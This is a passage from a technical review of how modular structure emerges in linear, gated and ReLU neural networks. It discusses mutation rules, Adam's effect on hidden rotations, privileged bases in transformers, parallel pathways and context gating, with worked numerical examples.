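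They also solved approximate equations for the population. Under the sum rule, selection holds x + y near 1, while x − y diffuses freely and its variance grows in proportion to time. Under the product rule, near (0, 1), the logarithm of x diffuses. It also drifts downwards, because a weight is equally likely to be multiplied by 0.5 or by 1.5, and doing both leaves 0.75 of its original value. Multipliers without this bias still produced sparse solutions, because selection limits how large the weights can become but not how small.

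### Counting the zeros

According to Friedlander and colleagues, A and B can together have at most D² − D zeros when G is a D-by-D matrix of full rank with no zero entries. The LU decomposition, which writes G as a lower triangular matrix times an upper triangular one, reaches this maximum, as does making one factor diagonal and leaving the other full. If G has k zeros, the maximum rises to D² − D + k. The product-rule simulations reached these maxima when entries below 0.1 per cent of the average entry of G were counted as zeros.

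For diag(3, 1), which has two zeros, the formula gives four zeros, and the private network has exactly four among its eight weights. For the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the formula gives two zeros, but a network with one unit for each singular mode has none. The product rule therefore favours few connections, as an L1 penalty does, rather than one unit per singular mode.

The formula holds for typical matrices but not for every full-rank matrix, although the paper states that it does. Suppose four hidden units compute x1 + x2, x1 − x2, x3 + x4 and x3 − x4. Two outputs are the sum and difference of the first and third units, and the other two are the sum and difference of the second and fourth. Every output depends on every input, yet 16 of the 32 weights are zero, while the maximum under the formula is 12.

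For diagonal goals, Friedlander and colleagues measured modularity as

M = 1 − (mean size of the off-diagonal entries) / (mean size of the diagonal entries).

The measure M uses the D largest entries of each matrix as the diagonal, wherever they are, because the hidden units can appear in any order. The private network has an M of 1. The mixed network has an M of 0.42, although both large entries in its W1 come from the same input. M works better for goals with equal strengths, such as twice the identity, where a 45-degree mixture has an M of 0.

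### When the mutation rule matters

The product rule produces modules only if selection is neither too strict nor too weak. Populations often stay on a plateau with a non-modular, suboptimal solution, and the mutations that let them escape temporarily reduce modularity. Selection that is too strict blocks this search. Very weak selection gives sparse matrices that are far from solving the task.

The sum rule can also produce sparse solutions if all the weights must be nonnegative. In the running example, we can see why from the exact solutions themselves. The map has no link from input 1 to output 2, so the units' contributions to that link must add up to zero. Nonnegative contributions can't cancel, so each one must be zero, and the same is true of the link from input 2 to output 1. Every unit that contributes to the map must therefore be private, whatever rule produced the weights. (This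 is a restriction on weights, whereas the previous section restricted activity.)

Other evolutionary explanations of modularity involve changes to the task or the fitness instead of the mutations. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies modularly varying goals, which change over time but share the same subproblems. One goal maps the input (1, 1) to itself, and another maps (1, −1) to itself. With a small penalty on squared entries, the first goal alone leads to a matrix whose entries are all 1/2, while switching between the two goals leads to the identity matrix. But this model has a single matrix and no hidden layer. In a two-layer network, switching goals could make the overall map modular, but under gradient descent it would still leave the hidden rotation free.

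Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved nonlinear networks, with and without a penalty for connections, to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q of the wiring was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network put the left and right inputs in different modules in 56 per cent of runs with the penalty and in none without it. Penalising the number of connections gave similar results to penalising their length. The product rule needs no such penalty, though Friedlander and colleagues expect the two to reinforce each other.

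### What Adam does to hidden rotations

Unlike gradient descent, the optimiser Adam behaves differently if the hidden units are rotated. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Rotation matters because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Only reordering the units and reversing their signs leave Adam's behaviour unchanged.

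Singh measured the effect in linear networks with one hidden layer. The networks were trained to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it, so many different maps fitted the data. Rotating the hidden layer at the start changed the map that Adam learned by about a third of its size, across 12 such tasks with four random rotations each. Reordering units and reversing signs moved the starting weights just as far but left the learned map the same to within numerical precision. Gradient descent learned the same map in every case.

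Singh also tested a version of Adam in which all the weights attached to the same input or output share one scale. It preserves hidden rotations but still gives different inputs and outputs different step sizes. The error in recovering the matrix was 0.57 with Adam, 0.46 with this version and 0.20 with a single scale for all weights. Breaking the rotation symmetry therefore accounts for only about 30 per cent of the difference between Adam and the single-scale version.

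These results concern the overall map. Singh did not report whether Adam aligns hidden units with particular inputs or singular modes, and no published study appears to have tested this in a linear network. The autoencoder experiments by Bao and colleagues come closest, but there Adam sped up an alignment that unequal weight penalties already favoured.

### A rule that favours mixed units

We can work out a simple case by hand with signSGD, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Adam's first step is almost identical because it divides each gradient by its own size. Suppose a network for diag(3,1) starts as a tiny private network with equal strengths, rotated by 10 degrees. The table compares its final incoming weights under the two rules, in the limit of small steps. The outgoing weights match the incoming ones throughout.

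| Stage | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start, multiplied by 10,000 | (0.98, 0.17) | (−0.17, 0.98) |
| End, gradient descent | (1.71, 0.17) | (−0.30, 0.98) |
| End, signSGD | (1.22, 0.71) | (−1.22, 0.71) |

Gradient descent keeps the 10-degree rotation, so the units end up nearly private. Under signSGD, the small cross-weights grow as fast as the large weights, so all the weights soon have nearly the same size. The weights from input 2 stop growing when the weak link reaches its target, and those from input 1 continue until the strong link does too, which produces the mixed network. Any other starting angle gives the same result, apart from the order and signs of the units, unless the angle is an exact multiple of 90 degrees.

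So scaling each weight's step separately is not enough to produce private units, because signSGD does this too but lets small weights catch up with large ones, whereas the product rule keeps them small. This calculation covers only one family of starting weights, and Adam's later steps can differ from signSGD's. But *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small nonlinear network. Gradient descent pointed every neuron along the same input axis, while Adam without momentum pointed some along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1).

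### Privileged bases in transformers

Most of the direct evidence comes from transformers, the networks behind large language models. Their layers pass information through a shared vector called the residual stream. In principle, we can rotate this vector without changing the network's output, as with a linear hidden layer. If training nevertheless makes individual coordinates special, researchers say the network has a privileged basis.

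Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested for a privileged basis using kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look Gaussian and have a kurtosis of about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3, and 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. Randomly rotating the recorded activity brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3.

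Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values appeared in the coordinates the layers used and not in the residual stream. They also ruled out the normalisation step as a cause and showed that rounding errors were an unlikely one. This left Adam as the leading candidate, though they had not trained a model without it.

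Caples and Neuhaus made that comparison in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although both models reached the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect in that model, but Caples and Neuhaus leave the exact mechanism open.

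More recent results are less uniform. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that making Adam less adaptive reduces these outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, an optimiser that preserves hidden rotations, on eight benchmarks and found only small differences in the kurtosis of activity. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, lower with Adam on two, and effectively tied on the other two.

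High kurtosis also isn't evidence of modules, because a few unusually active units need not share a role. Conversely, a layer can have clear modules and low kurtosis. Suppose half the units in a wide linear layer serve only the first link of diag(3,1) and the other half serve only the second, with equal weights and random signs. Input 1 then activates half the units equally strongly and leaves the rest silent, which gives a kurtosis of about 2.

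## Networks built with separate pathways or gates

In a fully connected linear network, groups of hidden units have to come from the starting weights, the penalties or the update rule. Researchers can also build groups into the wiring by leaving out connections or by switching parts of the network on and off. The design then fixes which units belong to each group, and training determines what each group does.

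### Parallel pathways

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied linear networks whose input feeds several separate stacks of layers, called pathways. The network's output is the sum of the pathways' outputs, and gradient descent trains all the pathways on the same squared error. Each singular mode can be carried by one pathway or several.

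With one hidden layer, the division into pathways is arbitrary, as Shi and colleagues note, because we could call any half of the layer a pathway. With more hidden layers, the wiring matters because no weights connect the hidden units of different pathways. A rotation that mixed units from different pathways would require such weights, so it is not possible. We can still freely rotate the hidden layers within each pathway.

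Suppose each pathway has D weight matrices that all contribute equally, and let k_a be the strength that pathway a has learned for a mode of strength s. Then

dk_a/dt = D k_a^(2 − 2/D) (s − the sum of k over all pathways).

When D is 2, each pathway grows in proportion to its own strength, so the ratio between two pathways never changes. When D is larger, growth is proportional to strength raised to a power above 1, so a small lead widens. The next table shows how two pathways end up sharing each link of diag(3,1) if they start at 0.0010 and 0.0009 on both links.

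| Weight matrices per pathway | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 and 1.42 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| 3 | 2.28 and 0.72 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 7 | 2.97 and 0.03 | 0.97 and 0.03 |

Shi and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with 1,000 units per hidden layer, using a task with eight items and 15 properties arranged in a hierarchy. With two weight matrices per pathway, the two pathways shared the modes roughly evenly. With seven, each of the strongest modes ran mainly through one pathway, and the random initialisation determined which one. In the limit of infinite width, all pathways start out identical and share every mode equally, so the concentration depends on the random differences that remain at finite width.

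A squared-weight penalty has a similar effect in deep pathways. With three matrices per pathway, the penalty for the strong link is 6.2 if one pathway carries it and 7.9 if two share it equally. With two matrices per pathway, the penalty is 6 in both cases.

Even when each mode concentrates in one pathway, different modes can end up in the same one. If the two links of diag(3,1) concentrate independently, they share a pathway in half of all runs. The squared-weight penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same whether the links share a pathway or not. When the links separate, every active unit in a pathway serves the same link, so the network has clean unit-level modules. If they share a pathway, its units can mix the links in any proportion, and the other pathway is nearly inactive.

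Jarvis and colleagues found that a comparable race between single units depended on imbalances in the units' starting weights. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) used parallel linear pathways to model experiments that deprived animals of sight in one eye. A deficit in one pathway early in training left the other to learn the singular modes, but a deficit had no effect on modes that the network had already learned.

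### Large steps spread the modes out again

These results assume very small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that large steps can undo the concentration. This happens because the network can't settle at a solution if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss there. Each step then overshoots by more than the error it corrects.

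For a mode shared among pathways with D matrices each, the curvature is D times the sum of k_a^(2 − 2/D). When D is above 2, this sum is largest if one pathway carries the whole mode and smallest if all the pathways share it equally. Kim and Lee found that training with large steps first concentrates the mode in one pathway, as training with small steps does. Oscillations then move strength from the dominant pathway to the others until the curvature is low enough for the step size.

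In the running example, with two pathways of three matrices each and half the squared error as the loss, we calculate that the strong link has a curvature of 13.0 in one pathway and 10.3 when split equally. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at the one-pathway solution with steps larger than 0.154, but it can settle at an equal split with steps up to 0.194. The weak link has a curvature of only 3 in one pathway, so steps in this range leave it there. One network can thus split its strong link between pathways and keep its weak link in one.

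Kim and Lee also tested pathways of unequal depth. With small steps, the shallower pathway takes over the mode because it learns faster when it starts at a low strength. At a strength of 0.001, a pathway with three matrices grows about six times as fast as one with seven. Large steps again spread the mode over both pathways. The theory assumes the pathways already line up with the singular modes, but a small network with tanh units behaved the same way.

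### Gates that come with the data

A gate is a number that multiplies the activity of a group of units or the signal along a set of connections, so a gate of zero switches that part of the network off. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, introduced gated deep linear networks, in which the data specify the gates for every example. The network is linear for any one setting of the gates. Because the gates change between examples, it can still compute functions that no linear network can. (The next section uses such gates to describe ordinary nonlinear units.)

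The gradient of each weight matrix is a sum over all the paths from input to output that pass through it. Each path's term is the product of the weights later on the path, the path's error and the weights earlier on the path. The gates affect only the error, which depends on averages over the examples in which the path is active. If two matrices are otherwise alike, the one that lies on more active paths learns faster.

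The equations simplify if the data for every path have the same singular directions and the starting weights line up with them. Each mode then evolves separately, and one number per mode is enough to describe each weight matrix.

Saxe and colleagues applied this to a routing task. The network had two hidden layers between seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, and they call these groups domains. In each example, the gates opened one input domain and one output domain, and the network had to produce the properties of one of four items in the open output domain. The connections between the two hidden layers were always on.

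Let n be the number of domains on each side, b1 the strength of a mode in each input and output matrix, and b2 its strength in the matrix between the hidden layers. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, with time suitably scaled,

db1/dt = (1/n) b2 b1 (s − b2 b1²) and db2/dt = b1² (s − b2 b1²).

The factor 1/n appears because each example uses only one input domain and one output domain, but every example uses the middle matrix. The quantity n b1² − b2² stays constant, so we can write b1 in terms of b2 and reduce the two equations to one. From small initial values, b2 ends up √n times as large as b1. With seven domains and a mode of strength 3, b1 reaches 1.04 and b2 reaches 2.76.

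### Routes the network never practised

Saxe and colleagues trained each input domain with only four of the seven output domains, which left 21 of the 49 input-output routes untrained. The network performed perfectly on these routes too. A given item produced the same activity in the first hidden layer whichever input domain it came through, so any output domain that gave the correct output for one input domain did so for all of them.

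All the input domains ended up with the same hidden rotation R. The wiring does not require this, since each domain could have used its own hidden directions. Saxe and colleagues explain the result as a race between possible solutions. When several routes use the same hidden directions, their gradients add up in the middle matrix, so the network learns a shared solution faster than separate ones, leaving little error for the separate ones to correct.

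They compared networks in which different numbers of routes passed through each hidden pathway. By their equations, if a network with ten input domains and ten output domains has one shared pathway instead of 100 separate ones, with weights of the same size, its input and output matrices learn 10 times as fast and its middle matrix 100 times as fast. The race between pathways therefore favours shared pathways over a separate module for each route.

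In the experiments with ten domains, the network generalised reliably only when the researchers trained each input domain with about 40 per cent of the output domains. Generalisation also required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained routes equally well, but they kept a different random representation for each input domain and failed on the untrained routes.

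The pattern held for images of digits, with 100 domains, and images of objects, with 40. The researchers created these domains by transforming the inputs and labels. Performance on untrained routes again became nearly perfect once about 40 per cent of routes had been trained. In all these tests, however, the gates already specified which route the network should use.

### When a module receives one input too many

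Separate modules might help a network to generalise if each one learns a simpler part of the task. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, examined this idea with a family of datasets that can each be solved in two ways. Each item has a few binary features, such as large or small, square or round, and red or blue. It also has identity features that are active for that item alone. The outputs likewise include binary features, which the network can copy from the inputs, and labels unique to each item.

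Three binary features give eight items. A linear network must see all eight to learn all the labels, but it can learn the mapping between binary features from three suitable items. Three items drawn at random suffice 57 per cent of the time, and four suffice 91 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues call a solution systematic if it predicts the binary outputs from the binary inputs alone, without using the identity features.

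They proved that an undivided linear network never learns this solution on any dataset in the family. An item's identity features always occur together with its binary features, so the strongest singular modes combine the two. As gradient descent learns such a mode, it strengthens the links from both the binary inputs and the identity inputs to the binary outputs.

In one worked example, each item has three copies of its identity feature, and an undivided network is trained from small weights on four items, one from each pair of opposites. On the other four items, each binary output reaches only 4/7 (57 per cent) of its correct value, because the identity features supplied the rest during training. A module that received only the binary features would reach 100 per cent. The undivided network still gets every sign right, so it would pass a test that scored only the sign.

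Dividing the network helps only if the division matches the task closely. Jarvis and colleagues considered a partly divided design that removed the influence of the binary inputs on the item labels. The module for the binary outputs still received the identity features, so that module did not become systematic. In the worked case, it would again reach only 57 per cent, because the training items and their inputs are unchanged. Only a network that separated both the inputs and the outputs learned the systematic mapping, and its designer had to know in advance which features belonged together.

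Jarvis and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on pictures of three handwritten digits to output a label for each digit and a label for the whole number, from 0 to 999. The digit labels generalised well when separate halves of the network produced the two kinds of label, even though both halves received the same picture. They generalised poorly in an undivided network with shared hidden layers. Separating only the outputs was enough in this test, perhaps because the pictures contained no ready-made feature for each whole number.

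### Learning the gates as well

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, let gradient descent train the gates along with the weights. Their basic network computes

y = c1 A1 x + c2 A2 x,

where A1 and A2 are the weight matrices of two modules and c1 and c2 are their gates. It alternated between two tasks in blocks, without any signal to identify the current task or announce a switch.

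If E is the remaining error in the map, module 1 changes in proportion to c1 E and module 2 in proportion to c2 E. While the gates c1 and c2 are equal, both modules change by the same amount, so differences between them can't grow. Each gate changes in proportion to the sum of the products of matching entries in its module and E, which measures their overlap.

Suppose module 1 has already learned task 1, the strong link alone, diag(3,0), and module 2 has learned task 2, the weak link alone, diag(0,1). When the task switches from 1 to 2, the error is diag(−3,1). Its overlap is −9 with module 1 and 1 with module 2, so gate 1 falls and gate 2 rises. The network can switch tasks this way without relearning its weights.

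Early in training, neither module matches a task and both gates drift. Sandbrink and colleagues found that a small difference between the modules can then reinforce itself by moving the gates apart. This makes the modules learn different things, so the gates respond faster at the next switch. After several blocks, each module had specialised in one task and the network adapted to switches much faster. They call this the flexible regime. Without the special conditions on the gates, the network stayed in a forgetful regime and overwrote both modules in every block.

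The flexible regime depended on three conditions:

- **Fast gates.** The gates must usually learn faster than the weights, so that they switch before the wrong module changes much. Tasks with many singular modes can make this unnecessary, because each mode adds to the gate's gradient.
- **Bounded, nonnegative gates.** Penalties discourage negative gates and keep the total size of the gates near 1, so when one gate rises the other tends to fall. Equal gates of one half satisfy the penalties just as well, so the penalties do not impose specialisation directly.
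- **Long blocks.** For the same total training time, longer blocks produced more specialisation.

Sandbrink and colleagues derived a formula for how well fast gates protect the modules. In their main experiment, the time constant was 0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights. By the formula, specialisation falls from 1 to 0.994 at the midpoint of a switch, when the gates are equal. If gates and weights learned at the same speed, it would fall to 0.71.

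The specialised modules also helped with new tasks. After training on three tasks, the flexible network quickly learned sums of two of them. A version with a separate gate for each output could also combine some outputs from one task with some from another. With four modules and only two tasks, however, the network spread each task over several modules unless training also included a penalty on squared weights, which let the spare gates decay to zero.

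### The same result without supplied modules

Sandbrink and colleagues then removed the modules and trained a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer. They gave the second layer a higher learning rate and a regularisation penalty, and again presented the tasks in blocks. The hidden units came to match one task or the other, and the outgoing weights changed each time the task switched so that the output used the units for the current task.

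This is a stronger case of self-organisation, because nobody had assigned units to groups. The researchers sorted the units by the task each matched best, which can make any layer look more orderly. But a network without the penalty showed no clear gating after the same sorting, so sorting alone doesn't explain the result.

Under gradient descent, neither training in blocks of tasks nor giving each layer its own learning rate breaks the hidden-rotation symmetry discussed earlier. If the starting weights are Gaussian, a preference for individual units must therefore come from the penalty on the second layer. The blocks and fast learning may still be necessary, but they could not produce that preference by themselves.

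In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), predefined groups of neurons compete during training. The results suggest that this competition can produce functional modules in standard architectures.

### Separate wiring with shared functions

Supplying groups does not guarantee that they specialise, as Béna and Goodman showed with their pairs of recurrent modules. In an earlier version of the experiment, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used 100 neurons per module and measured the wiring with the modularity score Q. If a fraction p of the possible cross-connections is present, the score is

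Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

with a maximum of 0.5 for two modules. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 1 per cent of the cross-connections remained. The third measure, based on masks that select the weights needed for each digit, rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4.

The later study varied the task and the rest of the wiring. Modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because each digit carried information about the other. They also specialised less when both modules received both digits. In that case the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules divided the work only when each was too small to recognise both digits. A shared output layer led to more specialisation than separate outputs that competed to give the answer, because one of the competing modules often made most of the decisions.

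Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single pair of digits. With many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. If the inputs were noisy, it continued to fall as the modules exchanged more information. A single score for a trained module would not show these changes.

These networks were nonlinear, so the thresholds may not apply to linear ones. But the linear modules of Jarvis and colleagues fail for a similar reason. A module tends to use information from outside its own part of the task when it can.

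### Supplied groups and learned roles

When the wiring fixes the groups of hidden units, only the groups' roles can self-organise, and sometimes the wiring fixes those too. In the fully divided network of Jarvis and colleagues, each module has access to only one part of the task, so it can learn only that part. In the network of Shi and colleagues, two equally deep pathways could each carry either link of diag(3,1), and training from a random start determines which pathway carries which link.

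Retraining from new random weights can distinguish these cases. If the same group takes the same role every time, something in the design probably assigns it. If the roles change between runs but remain separate within each run, the separation arose during training. Averaging over runs would hide the separation, because each of two identical pathways carries half of every mode on average, even if one carries nearly all of it in any given run.

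Within each pathway, the individual units are as undetermined as in an undivided network. The random-rotation test can show whether they form further groups, as long as the rotations stay within the pathway.

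## What changes when the units are nonlinear

The gates in the previous section came from the data or from extra trained variables, but ordinary nonlinear units act as their own gates. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so each example switches it on or off. Because of this switching, the hidden layer can no longer be rotated freely without changing the network's output, and most of the linear results depend on that freedom.

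### A rotation now changes the output

Suppose we replace the linear units of the running example with ReLUs and use only inputs that are zero or positive. The private network still computes diag(3,1) exactly, because its units never receive negative sums. The mixed network's outputs can change, because its units can receive negative sums, which ReLUs set to zero. When input 1 is 1 and input 2 is 0, its units receive sums of 1.22 and −1.22, so the outputs are 1.5 and 0.87 instead of 3 and 0.

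Reordering the units still leaves the output unchanged, so the layer keeps its permutation symmetry. Without the rotation symmetry of a linear layer, training could favour particular groups of units, but it doesn't have to, and any groups that form might not match the functions a researcher has in mind.

### The same task with three kinds of unit

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, compared linear units, ReLUs and sigmoidal units, whose activity follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. They sampled from the distribution of trained weights instead of following one training run. In this distribution, weights are less probable the larger their training error and the sum of their squares. They allowed almost no error, so the sampled networks fit the training data almost exactly. The procedure resembles very long training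 with weight decay and added noise.

They also divided the output by the number of hidden units, which forces the hidden layer to learn features of the task instead of relying on random ones. In their main test task, the inputs were orthogonal and belonged to three random classes. One class had half the inputs and the other two had a quarter each.

| Hidden units | Outgoing weights across units | Responses to the classes |
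|---|---|---|
| Linear | One Gaussian cloud | Every unit responds to every class, in graded strength |
| Sigmoidal | A few separate values | Large groups, each active for the same set of classes |
| ReLU | Three large outliers, the rest alike | Three units respond to one class each |

In the linear networks, the hidden units form the random cloud described in earlier sections. A unit's average response to each class is a fixed linear function of its outgoing weights, so its responses and outgoing weights match, as they do at minimum weight norm. These networks had two hidden layers, and the typical outgoing weight, calculated from van Meegen and Sompolinsky's formula, is 1.12 times as large for the biggest class as for the others. This is the cube root of the ratio between the mode strengths, which is the factor that each of the three balanced weight matrices should contribute.

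In the sigmoidal network, nearly all of the 500 hidden units fell into three groups, each active for two of the three classes. A small fourth group was active for all three. These groups are unit-level modules, since many units share a role, but no group is specific to one class. In the ReLU network, three of the 500 units carried the class information and were much more active than the rest. The other 497 responded similarly to all three classes.

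The three-class runs are not perfectly matched, because the target output for a wrong class was 0 in the linear network, 0.5 in the sigmoidal one and −0.5 in the ReLU one. However, a two-class task with identical targets and 500 units in every network produced the same three patterns. Networks trained on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 also produced them, and the patterns persisted on new images. With 100 colour photographs of objects, the sigmoidal network's groups appeared on the training images but not on new ones.

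### Why the input similarities look alike

The table of similarities between inputs was much the same for all three kinds of unit. This can happen because different activity patterns can give the same similarities. Suppose a layer has 100 units, 50 with an activity of 1 for class A only and 50 with an activity of 1 for class B only. The dot product of two inputs' activity patterns is then 50 if the inputs belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. A layer with only one active unit per class gives the same values if that unit's activity is 7.07. A layer in which every unit has an independent Gaussian response to each class, with mean 0 and variance 0.5, gives approximately the same values.

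The three layers are therefore at least approximately rotated versions of one another. Nothing in a linear network favours one over the others, but a nonlinearity can. A sigmoidal unit's activity can't exceed 1, and the output is an average over all the units. In a layer of 500, a single unit would need an outgoing weight of 500 to produce an output of 1, which gives a squared-weight penalty of 250,000. If 250 units contribute equally, each needs a weight of only 2, and the total penalty is 1,000.

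A ReLU has no such upper limit. We can also split one ReLU into several smaller copies without changing the sum of squared weights, so that sum doesn't explain why so few units represent the classes. The preference for few units must arise because sampling favours arrangements that many weight settings can produce.

### From reordering to groups

Linear units can exchange roles gradually, through a continuous series of rotations. During sampling, their outgoing weights moved across the whole Gaussian range. The units do not cluster around particular roles because no role is favoured over the others.

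Permutations have no intermediate steps of this kind. Suppose one sigmoidal unit responds to classes 1 and 2 and another responds to classes 2 and 3. Swapping them leaves the output unchanged, but a half-completed swap produces two units whose responses match neither original pattern. When the last hidden layer is very wide, such intermediate networks are so improbable that its units stay in their groups. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the units have different roles in each solution even though swapping them leaves the distribution over solutions unchanged.

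Groups can also exist without fixed members. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky added a second hidden layer to the sigmoidal network, the units in the first layer changed codes during sampling. But with its units sorted, that layer looked the same at the end of sampling as at the start.

These networks had no penalty on activity, so nonnegative units can form groups without one. But sigmoidal units and ReLUs are both nonlinear and nonnegative, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two properties. Other evidence suggests that nonnegativity matters. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that clusters of units carried out reusable pieces of computation when the activation function was restricted to positive values, and that removing a cluster impaired particular abilities. This fits the contrast Saha and colleagues found between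 softplus and tanh networks, and the mixed units Dorrell and colleagues found in the what-where task without nonnegativity and energy penalties.

### ReLUs as gates

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) connects ReLU networks to the gated linear networks of the previous section. For any ReLU network, we can build a gated linear network that computes the same output by setting its gates to match which ReLUs are active on each example. This is useful only when there are few distinct gating patterns, since otherwise the gated network is as hard to understand as the original.

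The earlier result that all linear units undergo one shared transformation also need not hold for gated units. If the gates stay fixed during training, only the examples on which a unit is active change its weights. Units active on the same examples share a transformation, while units active on different examples can move apart. Unlike a linear layer, a ReLU layer can therefore split a Gaussian cloud of starting weights into groups.

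Jarvis and colleagues first tested the idea on four points with three inputs each. The label depended on whether the first two inputs matched, a rule that no linear boundary can express. The third input also separated the labels, by a margin of 2Δ. One gated network had a pathway for each label and another had a pathway for each point. A ReLU network with 128 hidden units had the same learning curve as whichever gated network learned faster. The faster gated network changed at a Δ of about 0.82, so the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary even in some cases where a linear one would have worked.

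In the main task, the input specified an object and one of three contexts, and the network had to produce the object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one. A designer might build one module for the shared properties and one for each context.

The ReLU network's learning curve and outputs matched those of a gated network with four pathways, one active in every context and three active in two contexts each. No unit was specific to one context. A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly and didn't match the ReLU network's curve. With four and five contexts, each of the more selective pathways was active in all contexts but one.

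The gating that learns fastest again dominates. Jarvis and colleagues proved that removing inputs, outputs or suitable examples from a pathway can only lower the strength of its leading singular mode, which slows learning. They then simulated the two remaining ways to gate by context, and pathways reused across two contexts learned faster. So the units form groups with shared gating, but there isn't one group per function.

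Ablation could easily suggest, wrongly, that contexts 1 and 3 each have a pathway of their own. Deleting the pathway that is silent in context 3 would impair context 1 and leave context 3 intact, and deleting the pathway that is silent in context 1 would do the reverse. Together, these results would be a double dissociation between the two contexts.

In a network with two hidden layers, all the first-layer units were active on every example, so the first layer was in effect linear and the second layer did the gating. Small rotations of the first layer's activity that keep it all positive would leave the output unchanged, as rotations do in a linear network, so some of that network's freedom returns.

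### When the inputs already separate the task

In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) varied the inputs instead of the units. Each stimulus had three relevant binary features, four irrelevant ones and a signal indicating one of two contexts. A network with 200 hidden ReLU units sorted the stimuli into two categories, using a different random linear rule in each context. It learned between 1 and 20 such tasks at once.

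The inputs ranged from a low-dimensional extreme, where each feature had its own direction, to one where each of the 256 possible stimuli had its own direction, with blends of the two in between. The experimenters measured unit-level modules by the fraction of hidden units with an average activity below 0.01 in one context but not in the other. For subspace modules, they compared the overlap between activity patterns in the two contexts with the overlap when they split the stimuli by another feature.

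| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Unit-level modules | Unit-level modules |
| High-dimensional | Neither kind | Subspace modules only |

With low-dimensional inputs, the two contexts' rules usually can't be combined into one linear rule, so the hidden layer has to divide the problem. It could divide the stimuli by context or, for some tasks, by another feature. Johnston and Fusi calculated how many of these alternatives work if each rule depends on one feature. With three relevant features, an average of 2 work for one task, but only about 0.05 work for all ten when there are ten tasks. Dividing by context always works, which explains why the contexts' subspaces became more distinct as the number of tasks grew.

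With high-dimensional inputs, a linear network could solve every task. The ReLU network resembled a linear one in that its units formed no clusters and its subspaces followed the structure of the required outputs. For blended inputs, Johnston and Fusi trained separate networks on each component. Unit-level modules began to disappear at about the point where networks learned faster from the high-dimensional component, as we would expect if the faster solution determines what the hidden units do.

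The units that were active in only one context do not necessarily contradict Jarvis and colleagues, who found no such units. With only two contexts, a unit that is active in all but one is also active in exactly one. We would need at least three contexts to distinguish a unit dedicated to one context from a unit that is silent in just one.

A more serious conflict concerns the inputs. *When and why modular representations emerge*, a later version of Johnston and Fusi's work, concludes that modular units emerge for complex behaviour in general only when the input is low-dimensional. Yet van Meegen and Sompolinsky found clear groups when every input was at right angles to every other, which is as high-dimensional as inputs can be. They were looking for groups defined by class rather than context, and they sampled for a long time under a weight penalty that grew with the amount of data, whereas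 Johnston and Fusi trained for 20 passes through the data with Adam. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found similar codes without noise, and they consider the unusual penalty crucial. So the restriction to low-dimensional inputs is probably not a general rule about nonlinear units.

### Sparse weights in multitask networks

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* tests the effect of weight penalties. Its main network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLUs and received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b. It learned to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, with separate outputs for each rule.

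After training, the researchers deleted one weight at a time and measured how much each rule's output changed. They defined a rule's module as the quarter of the weights in each matrix that most affected its output. They then scored how specialised these selected weights were, from 0 if they mattered equally to all five rules to 1 if each mattered to only one.

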